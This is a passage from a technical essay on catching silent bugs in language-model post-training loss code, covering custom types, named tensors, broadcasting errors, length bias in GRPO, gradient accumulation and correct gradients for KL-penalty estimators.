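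The missing minus sign inside a conversion is the most troubling entry in the table, because it could reproduce the GPT-2 incident exactly. Suppose a refactor moves all sign changes into one helper function, $\mathrm{neg}(x) = -x$. The program builds the objective as $r + \mathrm{neg}(\beta\,\mathrm{KL})$ and then applies $\mathrm{neg}$ to the result, because the optimizer lowers a loss. If someone deletes the minus sign in the helper, $\mathrm{neg}(x)$ returns $x$, and the two steps produce

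$$r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

as the loss. Lowering this is the same as raising $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. One deleted character has reversed the reward once and the penalty twice, as in Jai and Writer's account.

The types would not catch this version. If both `__neg__` methods in the Python code called the faulty helper, negating the penalty would still give a `Reward`, adding it to $r$ would give another `Reward`, and negating the sum would give a `Loss`, so the code would pass the type checker even though the values were wrong. A type checker might have caught the GPT-2 bug if the mistake was in the training script, but not if it was in a shared helper. The mistake could plausibly have been in a helper, since people often refactor code to create one.

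Even then, the types make the error easier to find by hand. A stray minus sign could otherwise be anywhere in the training code, but the types limit most of the possible places to a few short functions, which a reviewer can read closely and a test can check with a single known number. One participant in the forum discussion thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented the original bug. That may be true, but someone would have to reread the code after every refactor, while a type checker can rerun its checks automatically.

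### How many real bugs do type checkers catch?

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, studied 400 randomly selected bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. They restored each program to its state just before the fix, added type annotations by hand to the code that the fix changed, and ran two type checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript. An annotation counted only if it was also correct for the fixed program, since a deliberately false one could make a checker report an error in any program.

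Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%). They caught mostly the same bugs, so together they caught 63. Of the bugs that both missed, 78% were errors in implementing the specification, where the program handled the right kinds of value but did the wrong thing with them.

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, repeated the experiment in Python, the language most AI researchers use. They took 400 issues labelled as defects from 210 projects and checked whether mypy reported an error that disappeared once the issue was fixed. It did for 43 of them, or 11%. Many of the issues turned out to be requests for improvements. Among the 219 that concerned faulty behaviour, mypy caught 33, again 15%.

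Both papers present their figures as lower bounds, because the bugs had already survived whatever testing and review the projects did, and a checker would have caught others while the programmer was still typing. But the researchers knew where each bug was when they added the annotations, an advantage ordinary developers don't have.

A newer study, *How Well Static Type Checkers Work with Gradual Typing* (2023), compares three Python checkers on 40 real bugs. Its results can't be used to update the 15% figure, because it includes only bugs already known to involve types.

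Comparisons between whole projects are less encouraging. *To Type or Not to Type? A Systematic Comparison* (2022) finds that bug fixes made up 20.6% of the changes in a sample of TypeScript projects and 12.6% in a sample of JavaScript projects. The TypeScript projects also took about a day longer to fix a bug. These results suggest that adopting a typed language doesn't guarantee fewer bugs. They don't show that types cause bugs, because teams may choose TypeScript for harder projects or record their fixes more carefully.

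None of these percentages transfers easily to objective code. Of the 43 issues mypy caught, the largest group was 14 mishandled empty values, and seven more involved confusion between kinds of text. A loss function mostly does arithmetic on arrays, so it offers fewer chances for such mistakes. The Python sample also leans heavily towards other kinds of software. Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, accounts for 101 of the 400 issues. With standard types alone, the share caught in objective code could well be below 15%.

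Custom types could raise the share of bugs a type checker catches. Gao and colleagues would have counted a flipped sign as a specification error, because the value is a number both before and after the flip. Once `Reward` and `Loss` are separate types, the same mistake in a training script becomes a type error.

Such types work only where people can say in advance what each value means. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that learning systems are poorly suited to type checking because they are hard to specify. This is a fair description of a trained model, because nobody can define in advance the correct answer to most requests it receives. The loss that trains the model is much easier to specify, because its formula often fits on one line and each symbol has a fixed role.

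## Could named tensors stop a loss from averaging over the wrong axis?

A type such as `Reward` records what the numbers in an array mean, but not how they are arranged. The loss for a language model usually starts as a table with one row per response and one column per token. The code multiplies the table by a mask, adds up the entries along one or both axes, and divides by a count. The result can be a single number even if one of these steps is wrong. In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert counts wrong masks and mismatched shapes among the hardest bugs in this work because they are silent.

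### How broadcasting hides a mistake

An array's shape lists the size of each axis, so an array of shape (2, 8) has two rows and eight columns. An array of shape (3) is a list of three numbers, while one of shape (3, 1) is a table with three rows and one column. Both can hold the same three numbers, but a tensor library treats them differently.

When code combines two arrays, PyTorch compares their shapes starting from the last axis. Two sizes are compatible if they are equal or one of them is 1. If one array has fewer axes, PyTorch treats the missing ones as having size 1. It then repeats each array along its size-1 axes until the shapes match. Programmers depend on this behavior, which is called broadcasting. For example, Lambert's GRPO code multiplies a column of advantages, one per response, by a table of token ratios, and broadcasting applies each advantage to every token in its row.

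The same rule causes problems when code combines a tensor of shape (3, 1) with one of shape (3). PyTorch treats the second tensor as a single row, repeats the first tensor's column across and the row downwards, and returns a 3-by-3 table of results.

Suppose a reward model scores three preference pairs. The chosen responses score 5, 3 and 1, and the rejected ones score 4, 2 and 0. Every margin is 1, so the reward-model loss should be 0.313. But a refactor has removed the extra axis from the rejected scores and left it on the chosen ones, so the subtraction gives this:

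| | Rejected: 4 | Rejected: 2 | Rejected: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Chosen: 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chosen: 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Only the diagonal holds the intended margins. The other entries compare the chosen response to one prompt with the rejected response to another. The average loss over the table is 0.747, an unremarkable value, and the average margin is 1 over either the diagonal or the whole table. In a batch of 64 pairs, only 64 of the 4,096 comparisons would be intended. The reward model would probably still learn to prefer good answers, but the loss would also push it to score the chosen answer to a hard prompt above the rejected answer to an easy one, which is not part of the Bradley–Terry formula.

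A similar slip can stop learning. In Lambert's simplest reinforcement-learning loss, the code subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward to get an advantage, multiplies the advantages by the responses' log-probabilities, and takes the negative of the mean. If the rewards have shape (B, 1), where B is the number of responses, and the log-probabilities have shape (B), the multiplication produces a B-by-B table. The mean of that table equals the average advantage times the average log-probability. Because subtracting the average reward makes the average advantage zero, the loss and its gradient are zero apart from rounding, and the model learns nothing. A user who knows that GRPO losses often start near zero might not find a loss near zero suspicious.

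### From comments to run-time checks

The weakest remedy is a comment that gives a tensor's shape. Lambert marks lines of code with notes such as `# (B, L-1)`, and a docstring in verl gives the shape of the token rewards as batch size by response length. These help a reader, but Python never checks them, and they can become wrong when somebody edits the code.

The library jaxtyping turns these notes into checks. Despite its name, it also works with PyTorch. Lambert's GRPO code computes its masked loss in one line:

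```python
loss = ((per_token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)).mean()
```

Python counts from zero, so `dim=1` means the second axis, the tokens. With jaxtyping, the line becomes a function with declared shapes:

```python
from beartype import beartype
from jaxtyping import Float, jaxtyped
from torch import Tensor

@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def masked_loss(
    token_loss: Float[Tensor, "response token"],
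    mask: Float[Tensor, "response token"],
) -> Float[Tensor, ""]:
    per_response = (token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)
    return per_response.mean()
```

When the program calls this function, the checker reads the sizes of the first argument, say 2 responses and 8 tokens, and requires the mask to have the same sizes. It rejects a mask of shape (1, 8), which broadcasting would otherwise apply to both responses.

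It doesn't catch `dim=0` in place of `dim=1`. The code would average over the responses at each token position, then over the positions. The result would still be a single number, as declared, and the annotations cover only the function's inputs and outputs. A programmer can catch the mistake by moving the first average into its own function, declared to return one number per response. With `dim=0` that function would return eight numbers instead of two, and the check would fail.

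Even then, the check compares only the sizes of the axes, not their meanings. If a batch has 8 responses of 8 tokens each, averaging over either axis returns eight numbers and the check passes. Wen and colleagues found a similar case in which square matrices passed every shape check.

### Giving the axes names

In the essay *Tensor Considered Harmful* (2019), Alexander Rush argued for named axes throughout: operations would refer to axes by name, and broadcasting would match names instead of positions. Chiang, Rush and Barak carried the idea over to mathematics in *Named Tensor Notation* (2021), where each operation in a formula shows the names of the axes it works on. In that style, for per-token losses $\ell$, a mask $M$ and $G$ responses, two common ways of averaging look like this:

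$$L_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{response, token}} M\,\ell}{\sum_{\text{response, token}} M} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{responses}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{\text{response}} \frac{\sum_{\text{token}} M\,\ell}{\sum_{\text{token}} M}$$

Several Python libraries offer named axes, including xarray for scientific data and Haliax and Penzai for JAX, a machine-learning library from Google. PyTorch has its own version, which it labels a prototype. In Haliax, the masked loss becomes:

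```python
import haliax as hax

def masked_loss(token_loss, mask):
    total = hax.sum(token_loss * mask, axis="token")
    count = hax.sum(mask, axis="token")
    return hax.mean(total / count, axis="response")
```

A programmer can still average over `"response"` where the formula has "token", and Haliax will accept it. But because the axes are named, a reviewer can spot the mistake without working out which axis is number 1.

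Named axes help more with the accidental table. If the chosen and rejected scores both have an axis called `pair`, xarray, Haliax and Penzai match the two axes by name and return one margin per pair. PyTorch's named tensors, which still line axes up by position, raise an error because `pair` is in two different positions.

This protection depends on consistent names. If one function calls the axis `pair` and another calls it `batch`, xarray and Penzai treat the two names as separate axes and build the full table again. Haliax would raise an error instead, because it combines two arrays only if one has all the axes of the other.

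Naming an array's axes doesn't help when its contents are wrong. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes masks that let prompt tokens into the loss, and rewards placed in the last column of the array instead of on the last token the model generated. In both cases, every shape and name is still correct.

Misaligned tokens are a borderline case. A language model's output at one position is a prediction about the next token, so Lambert's code drops the last column of the predictions and the first column of the mask. If someone dropped the mask's last column instead, the shapes would still agree, but the loss would skip the first token of every response. Names could expose this error if the code used `position` for one axis and `next_position` for the other, and renamed them only in one carefully tested function.

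### Checking shapes before the run

Python 3.11 introduced *variadic generics*, which let a class take any number of type labels. A programmer can then write `Tensor[Response, Token]`, and mypy or Pyright, another widely used checker, can reject a `Tensor[Response]` in its place before the program runs. But someone must first declare how every operation affects the labels, and PyTorch's own annotations give all arrays the single type `Tensor`. PEP 646, the proposal for this feature, also left out arithmetic on sizes, which Lambert's code would need because dropping a column turns L tokens into L − 1.

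*Dependent types* are more powerful because a type can contain a value, such as a number of tokens. Lean has them, and George and colleagues' framework uses them to include each tensor's shape in its type. The number of responses $b$ and the number of tokens $t$ are then separate variables, so using one in place of the other is a type error even if both equal 8 in some batch. A library can also restrict subtraction to arrays of identical shape, so that stretching an array requires an explicit step.

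Averaging a $b$-by-$t$ table over the wrong axis gives $t$ numbers, and averaging those gives a scalar, which is a valid type for a loss. Unless the programmer declares the shape of the intermediate result, a static checker misses this error, just as jaxtyping does.

### Three ways to average

Suppose a batch contains one response of 2 tokens, each with a loss of 1.0, and one of 8 tokens, each with a loss of 0.5. The losses add up to 6.

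| Aggregation | Calculation | Loss | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 6 ÷ 10 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of response means | (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Constant divisor of 8 per response | 6 ÷ 16 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The `dim=0` mistake gives 0.5625, which looks no less plausible than the others.

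All three rules in the table are in use. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL users can choose the mean of response means (`grpo`), the mean over all tokens (`dapo`, the default), or a constant divisor (`dr_grpo`). Masters and colleagues list denominators and training-loss calculations among the choices that can change reported results. A checker can identify one of these rules as a bug only if someone has specified which rule the developers want.

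### Length bias

GRPO's original formula takes the mean of response means. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this biases training, because each token in a short response gets more weight than each token in a long one. In the example above, the weight is four times as large. Per token, training therefore reinforces short right answers more than long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

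To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO, a modified version that uses a constant divisor, limited this growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks substantially shorter. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant divisor.

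The finding matters for oversight because people often interpret longer responses as a sign that a model has learned to reflect on its work. If the divisor causes part of the growth in length, that interpretation overstates what the model has learned.

The size of the effect is unsettled. *RL in Name Only* (2025) also finds the bias in GRPO and attributes much of it to wrong answers. In its experiments, a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than on right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance within a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect there. It reports a stronger effect in the variant GSPO.

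GRPO's formula includes the division by length, so code that performs it is correct, and any fault is in the specification. GRPO adapts an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose objective, as given in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, adds up the per-token terms without dividing by length. The paper examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided by response length.

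The paper suggests that programmers carried over the habit of dividing the loss by each row's length from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In pretraining, every row has the same number of tokens, so the divisor is constant. In reinforcement learning, the lengths vary, so the same code changes how much each token counts.

Whether these five implementations have a bug depends on which formula they were supposed to follow. Lambert writes the PPO loss in two ways. The first divides by the number of tokens, and the second averages over time steps without specifying how to weight responses of different lengths. Dividing by length is correct under the first version. Named notation would have forced an author to choose a weighting. In code, names would make that choice visible but couldn't show that it was wrong.

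Changing the divisor may not remove length bias. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared several preference-training methods, including SimPO, a relative of DPO that normalises for length. Models trained with SimPO produced shorter answers but, like those trained with DPO, remained strongly biased towards length. Two methods that used the reward model's scores directly, instead of turning them into preference pairs, didn't show this bias.

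### Gradient accumulation

A large batch often doesn't fit into a processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model's weights. This is called gradient accumulation.

Suppose the developers want the mean over all tokens, 0.60 in the example, but each of the two responses is in its own micro-batch. Naive code takes the token mean of each micro-batch, which gives 1.0 and 0.5, and then averages them to get 0.75. The objective then depends on how many responses fit into memory at once. Correct code divides each micro-batch's sum by the token count of the whole batch, which gives 2 ÷ 10 + 4 ÷ 10 = 0.60.

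This bug has recurred across libraries. In October 2024, the developers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, drew wide attention to it in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A proposed change to Liger, a LinkedIn project with faster versions of common loss functions, fixes it for several losses related to GRPO. Liger divided the summed loss by the number of unmasked tokens in the current micro-batch, so tokens in micro-batches with fewer such tokens counted for too much. The change supplies the token count for the whole batch and tests the result against TRL's formula.

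Even TRL's behaviour is hard to establish from written descriptions. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods in TRL, notes that the loss covers the tokens in a batch but not those in the accumulated batch. The contributor to Liger describes TRL's code as dividing by the total over all micro-batches. The two descriptions can't both be right for the same version, and in the example one gives 0.75 and the other 0.60.

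Named tensors do not catch this bug. Every micro-batch has correctly named axes, and the program loops over the micro-batches, so there is no micro-batch axis to name. Nominal types are more promising. The loss function could return a `TokenSum` instead of a `Loss`, and the only function that converts a `TokenSum` into a `Loss` could require a `BatchTokenCount`. If the micro-batch's own count had a different type, a programmer who passed it in would get an error before training started.

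Named tensors also can't catch a factor that the code leaves out. *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026) traces gradients about 100 times larger than TRL's to a correction that Liger did not apply. The rest of the calculation had valid shapes.

### A whole-response ratio in a per-token penalty

The TRL bug that Bajaj describes is a harder test, because it combines two arrays that really do belong to the same responses.

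When GRPO reuses responses for several updates, the policy that generated them is out of date after the first update, so the estimate of the KL penalty needs correcting. As Hugging Face documents it, the correction from the DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report multiplies each token's KL estimate $k_{i,t}$ by that token's own ratio $w_{i,t}$. Hugging Face's version has the older policy in the ratio's denominator, which fits the purpose better than the reference model used in Bajaj's paper, because the older policy generated the responses.

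GSPO, short for Group Sequence Policy Optimization, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio per response, their geometric mean:

$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)*, from the documentation of SWIFT, another training library, explains that the correction should apply to whole responses because that is what graders usually score.

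TRL stored whichever ratio the user had selected in a single variable. This was a table with one entry per token for ordinary GRPO, but a column of shape (B, 1) for GSPO. The KL correction multiplied the per-token estimates by this variable, and with GSPO, broadcasting repeated the column across the tokens.

For example, a two-token response might have ratios of 2 and 0.5, exaggerated for clarity, and KL estimates of 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying each estimate by its own token's ratio gives 0.8 and 0.05, or 0.85 in total. The faulty code multiplies both estimates by the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1, so its total is 0.5. If the two estimates were swapped, the correct total would be 0.4, and the faulty code would overstate the penalty instead of understating it.

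At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and both versions return the same number. Their gradients still differ, because the ratio depends on the model's weights. In the part of the gradient that comes from the ratio, the correct code weights the first token, which has moved far from the reference model, by 0.4 and the second, which has barely moved, by 0.1. The faulty code weights both by the average, 0.25, regardless of which has moved further.

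The bug may have affected few runs. According to the documentation from around version 1.6 of TRL, the KL penalty, the correction and the whole-response ratio were all off by default, so a user had to change three settings to trigger it. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing the GSPO paper also leave the KL penalty at zero. By about version 1.10, the correction was on by default, so a user had to change only two. Bajaj writes that benchmark scores looked plausible during affected runs, but the paper presents no measurements from such a run, so the harm to any trained model is unknown.

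Named axes alone would not have caught this bug. The KL estimates have the axes `response` and `token`, and the ratio has only `response`. Even Haliax's strict rule allows multiplying them, because one array has all the axes of the other. Banning this kind of broadcasting isn't practical, since GRPO needs it to apply each response's advantage to its tokens.

The programmer could turn the bug into an error by declaring that the KL correction takes a ratio with both axes. In jaxtyping, the annotation `Float[Tensor, "response token"]` would reject a (B, 1) array whenever the table had more than one token column. The programmer would need to know that the formula has a ratio for each token, and plausibly would. If the person who added the correction was thinking only of the default setting, they would naturally have written this declaration, and the check would have failed the first time somebody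 combined the correction with GSPO.

A declaration helps only as long as people trust it over other code. Liger originally used a separate ratio for each token in the KL correction, as the DeepSeek formula does. The same proposed change that fixes Liger's gradient accumulation also replaces this per-token ratio with TRL's whole-response ratio, on the grounds that the difference from TRL is a bug. It edits the reference code in Liger's tests to match, so a correct implementation would fail them.

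## Does the gradient in the code match the formula?

An optimizer updates a model's weights using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. If the code computes the wrong gradient, it can train the model towards a different objective even when the loss and every type and axis are correct.

PyTorch and similar libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation. They record every arithmetic operation as the program runs, then apply the chain rule to the record. The result is the exact derivative of the recorded arithmetic, apart from rounding. But the tokens of a sampled response are fixed in this calculation, even though different weights would have made other tokens more likely.

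### The missing part of the gradient

Suppose the objective is the average of some quantity $f(y,\theta)$ over the responses that the policy writes:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y,\theta)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, both are averages over the policy's own responses:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(y,\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(y,\theta)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

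The first term, the *path-wise* part, describes how $f$ changes for a given response. The second, the *score-function* part, describes how the policy's probabilities of giving each response change. A program that samples $y$, computes $f$ and differentiates the result gets only the path-wise part.

This omission is easy to notice for the reward. The reward of a finished response doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its path-wise part is zero, and methods such as GRPO supply the score-function part explicitly. The omission is harder to notice for the KL penalty, because its formula contains $\pi_\theta$ and differentiating it appears to work.

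Programmers commonly estimate the penalty from a sampled response in one of three ways. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, they are:

$$k_1 = -\log r \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2 \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition, and the average of $k_3$ is the same because the average of $r$ under the policy is 1. The average of $k_2$ is close to the KL divergence only when the two models are similar.

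The reference model is frozen, so $\nabla \log r = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and the gradients are:

$$\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi_\theta \qquad \nabla k_2 = -\log r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta \qquad \nabla k_3 = (1-r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$$

The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is $\sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Using $k_1$ as a loss therefore has no effect on average.

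That also means $k_1$ has no path-wise part, so the true gradient of the penalty is its score-function part, the average of $-\log r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Differentiating $k_2$ gives exactly this gradient.

For $k_3$, the remaining term is the average of $-r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which equals $-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. This is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has the two models in the opposite order from the intended penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Most of this literature calls the intended penalty the *reverse* KL and the other the *forward* KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

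The gradient is easy to check for a policy with only two possible responses, A and B. The policy has one weight $\theta$ and produces A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.8$. The reference policy gives each response probability 0.5. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.222$.

| Used as a loss | Value at A | Value at B | Average value | Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Average gradient |
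|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

A unit test that compared the average value with the true KL divergence would accept $k_1$ and $k_3$ and reject $k_2$, even though only $k_2$ has the right gradient. Nominal types and named axes can't distinguish the three estimators, because they all produce a `Loss` of the same shape.

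A test of the gradient itself does work:

```python
import torch

theta = torch.tensor(4.0).log().requires_grad_()      # p = 0.8
p = torch.stack([theta.sigmoid(), 1 - theta.sigmoid()])
log_ratio = p.log() - torch.tensor([0.5, 0.5]).log()  # policy over reference
k3 = (-log_ratio).exp() - 1 + log_ratio

intended = (p * log_ratio).sum()       # gradient 0.222
as_loss = (p.detach() * k3).sum()      # gradient 0.300
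```

The call to `detach` makes PyTorch treat the sampling probabilities as constants, as it effectively does when a program averages over samples. Without the call, the last line also has a gradient of 0.222.

### What the wrong direction rewards

The forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the reference, so either one pulls the policy back. Their effects differ once a reward pulls the other way. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the best policy under each. (They use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.) For a reward $R(y)$, the intended penalty leads to the policy that DPO is built on, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, while the one that $k_3$ enforces leads to

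$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The two formulas then give the rewarded response these probabilities:

| Probability under the reference | Intended penalty | $k_3$ as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.995% | 95% |
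| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 90% |

The second row matters for alignment because the reward model is more likely to be wrong about responses that the reference almost never generates. The forward KL does little to keep the policy from making those responses more likely. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than the reference does, the correct gradient weights it by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The gradient of $k_3$ weights it by $1-r$, which can never exceed 1.

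These are theoretical optima for a single choice. To reach them, a real policy would first have to sample a one-in-a-million response, and developers usually stop training long before that point.

### How much it matters in practice

Tang and Munos found code that differentiates KL estimates in several open-source projects, including TRL, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. They first measured the effect on a policy that chooses among 100 options, few enough to compute the exact gradient. When the policy started away from the reference, the divergence grew under a $k_1$ loss, probably because the gradient of that loss was pure noise. A $k_3$ loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than a correct estimator. Once they added a reward, $k_3$ led to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

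With language models, the effect depended on how far the policy was from the reference. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics with an exact-match reward. The $k_1$ loss gave the least reward for a given amount of divergence, whatever the value of $\beta$, but $k_3$ performed about as well as the correct estimator. The researchers suggest that this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. This fits the two-response example, where the gradients are 0.097 and 0.100 when $p = 0.6$.

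In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which was large at the start. Training with the correct estimator steadily reduced the divergence, while training with $k_3$ reduced it only slightly.

A programmer can also put the KL estimate in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The code then treats the estimate as a constant and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which gives only the score-function part of the gradient. For $k_1$, that part is the whole gradient, so moving $k_1$ from the reward to the loss disables the penalty. For $k_3$, that part is −0.078 in the two-response example, so moving $k_3$ from the loss to the reward reverses the penalty and pushes the policy further from the reference.

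*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, again using mathematics problems.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the example (correct: 0.222) | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.222 | Stable, with higher scores than $k_3$ in the loss |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
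| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |

At $\beta = 0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss improved the Qwen model's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training topic. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The paper also lists the settings that select the unbiased version in the training libraries verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

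A correct penalty isn't always better than none. In another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model trained without a KL penalty did best. But training without a penalty became unstable when several updates passed before new responses reached the trainer, and either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss helped stabilise it.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a clearer failure in diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. With $k_1$ in the loss, the estimated KL fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so a clearly negative average in the training logs is a warning sign.

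Tang and Munos computed rewards by checking answers automatically, as did Shah and colleagues, and both papers measured accuracy or divergence. The penalty matters more for alignment when the policy can exploit mistakes in a learned reward model. Neither paper tests that case, so their results could understate the harm from a wrong gradient.

### Whole responses

Tang and Munos describe a second error that remains even if the gradient for each token is right. An early token affects which text comes later, so if an opening phrase tends to lead into passages where the policy and the reference differ strongly, the full gradient makes that phrase less likely. Code that computes a separate KL gradient for each token and adds them up leaves out this effect.

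The complete version multiplies each token's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. In the imitation experiment, it reduced the divergence faster than the best per-token version.

Multiplying $k_3$ by the token's ratio $w$ fixes the first error but not the second. This is the per-token KL correction that TRL combined incorrectly with GSPO. At the first update, $w$ equals 1 but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the product rule restores the score-function part: $0.300 - 0.078 = 0.222$. TRL's whole-response ratio distorted this part.

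### A meaning for programs that sample

Programmers could avoid these errors if a tool derived the gradient from the objective, including its random choices. In 2015, Schulman, Heess and colleagues proposed one way to do this, called stochastic computation graphs. The programmer describes the calculation as a graph in which some nodes compute values and others draw samples. A general rule then produces a substitute loss that ordinary automatic differentiation handles correctly. The rule multiplies each sample's log-probability by the sum of the costs that depend on that sample, treating those costs as constants, and then adds the costs themselves.

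This also covers whole responses, because the penalties on later tokens depend on earlier tokens. But the guarantee applies to the graph, so an inaccurate graph can still give a wrong gradient.

A program in a probabilistic programming language describes a probability distribution over its possible results, which the language's semantics assigns to it. This gives "the correct gradient" a precise definition, the derivative of that distribution's average, so people can prove that a tool computes it.

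Lew, Huot and colleagues (2022), in *ADEV*, built such a tool. It takes a program that makes random choices and produces a second random program, whose average result is the derivative of the first one's average. Lightly adapted, the KL penalty for the two-response policy looks like this in its language:

```
kl : I -> R~
kl = \p. E (do { b <- flip_REINFORCE p;
                 let q = if b then p else 1 - p;
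                 return (log q - log 0.5) })
```

The type `I` contains the numbers between 0 and 1. The function `flip_REINFORCE` returns true with probability `p`, and true stands for response A. The block in braces computes $k_1$. It has the type `P R`, a random program that returns a real number. The operator `E` turns it into an `R~`, an estimator whose average is the quantity of interest. ADEV differentiates functions that return an `R~`, so the programmer has to specify where the average is taken.

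ADEV then replaces each number with a pair containing its value and its derivative. With the logit $\theta$ as the weight, $p$ becomes (0.8, 0.16), because the derivative of $\sigma(\theta)$ is $p(1-p)$. The constant 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0).

| Step | If the flip gives A | If the flip gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the outcome | (0.8, 0.16) | (0.2, −0.16) |
| Its logarithm | (−0.223, 0.2) | (−1.609, −0.8) |
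| Subtract log 0.5 | (0.470, 0.2) | (−0.916, −0.8) |
| Apply the rule for `flip_REINFORCE` | 0.2 + 0.470 × 0.2 = 0.294 | −0.8 + (−0.916) × (−0.8) = −0.067 |

Ordinary automatic differentiation would stop at the third row and return 0.2 or −0.8, which average to zero. The last row adds the missing score-function term, the value multiplied by the derivative of the outcome's log-probability. The average is now $0.8 \times 0.294 - 0.2 \times 0.067 = 0.222$.

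Lew and colleagues prove that this holds for every program in the language. They define what a correct derivative means for each type of value, including functions and random programs, then prove that each basic operation meets its definition. For `flip_REINFORCE`, the proof is essentially the two-part formula for $\nabla L$ above. They then show by induction that any program built from these operations also has a correct derivative. A new operation, such as choosing one token from a large vocabulary, needs its own proof, but the rest of the argument stays the same.

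ADEV also changes which estimator a programmer should use. Applied to $k_3$, it gives 0.094 for A and 0.733 for B, which again average to 0.222. Applied to $k_2$, it gives an average of 0.172, which is the correct derivative of $k_2$'s average value but not of the KL divergence. With ADEV, an estimator with the right average value always has the right average gradient, so a programmer no longer needs to know that $k_2$ happens to work without ADEV.

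### Errors that the types catch

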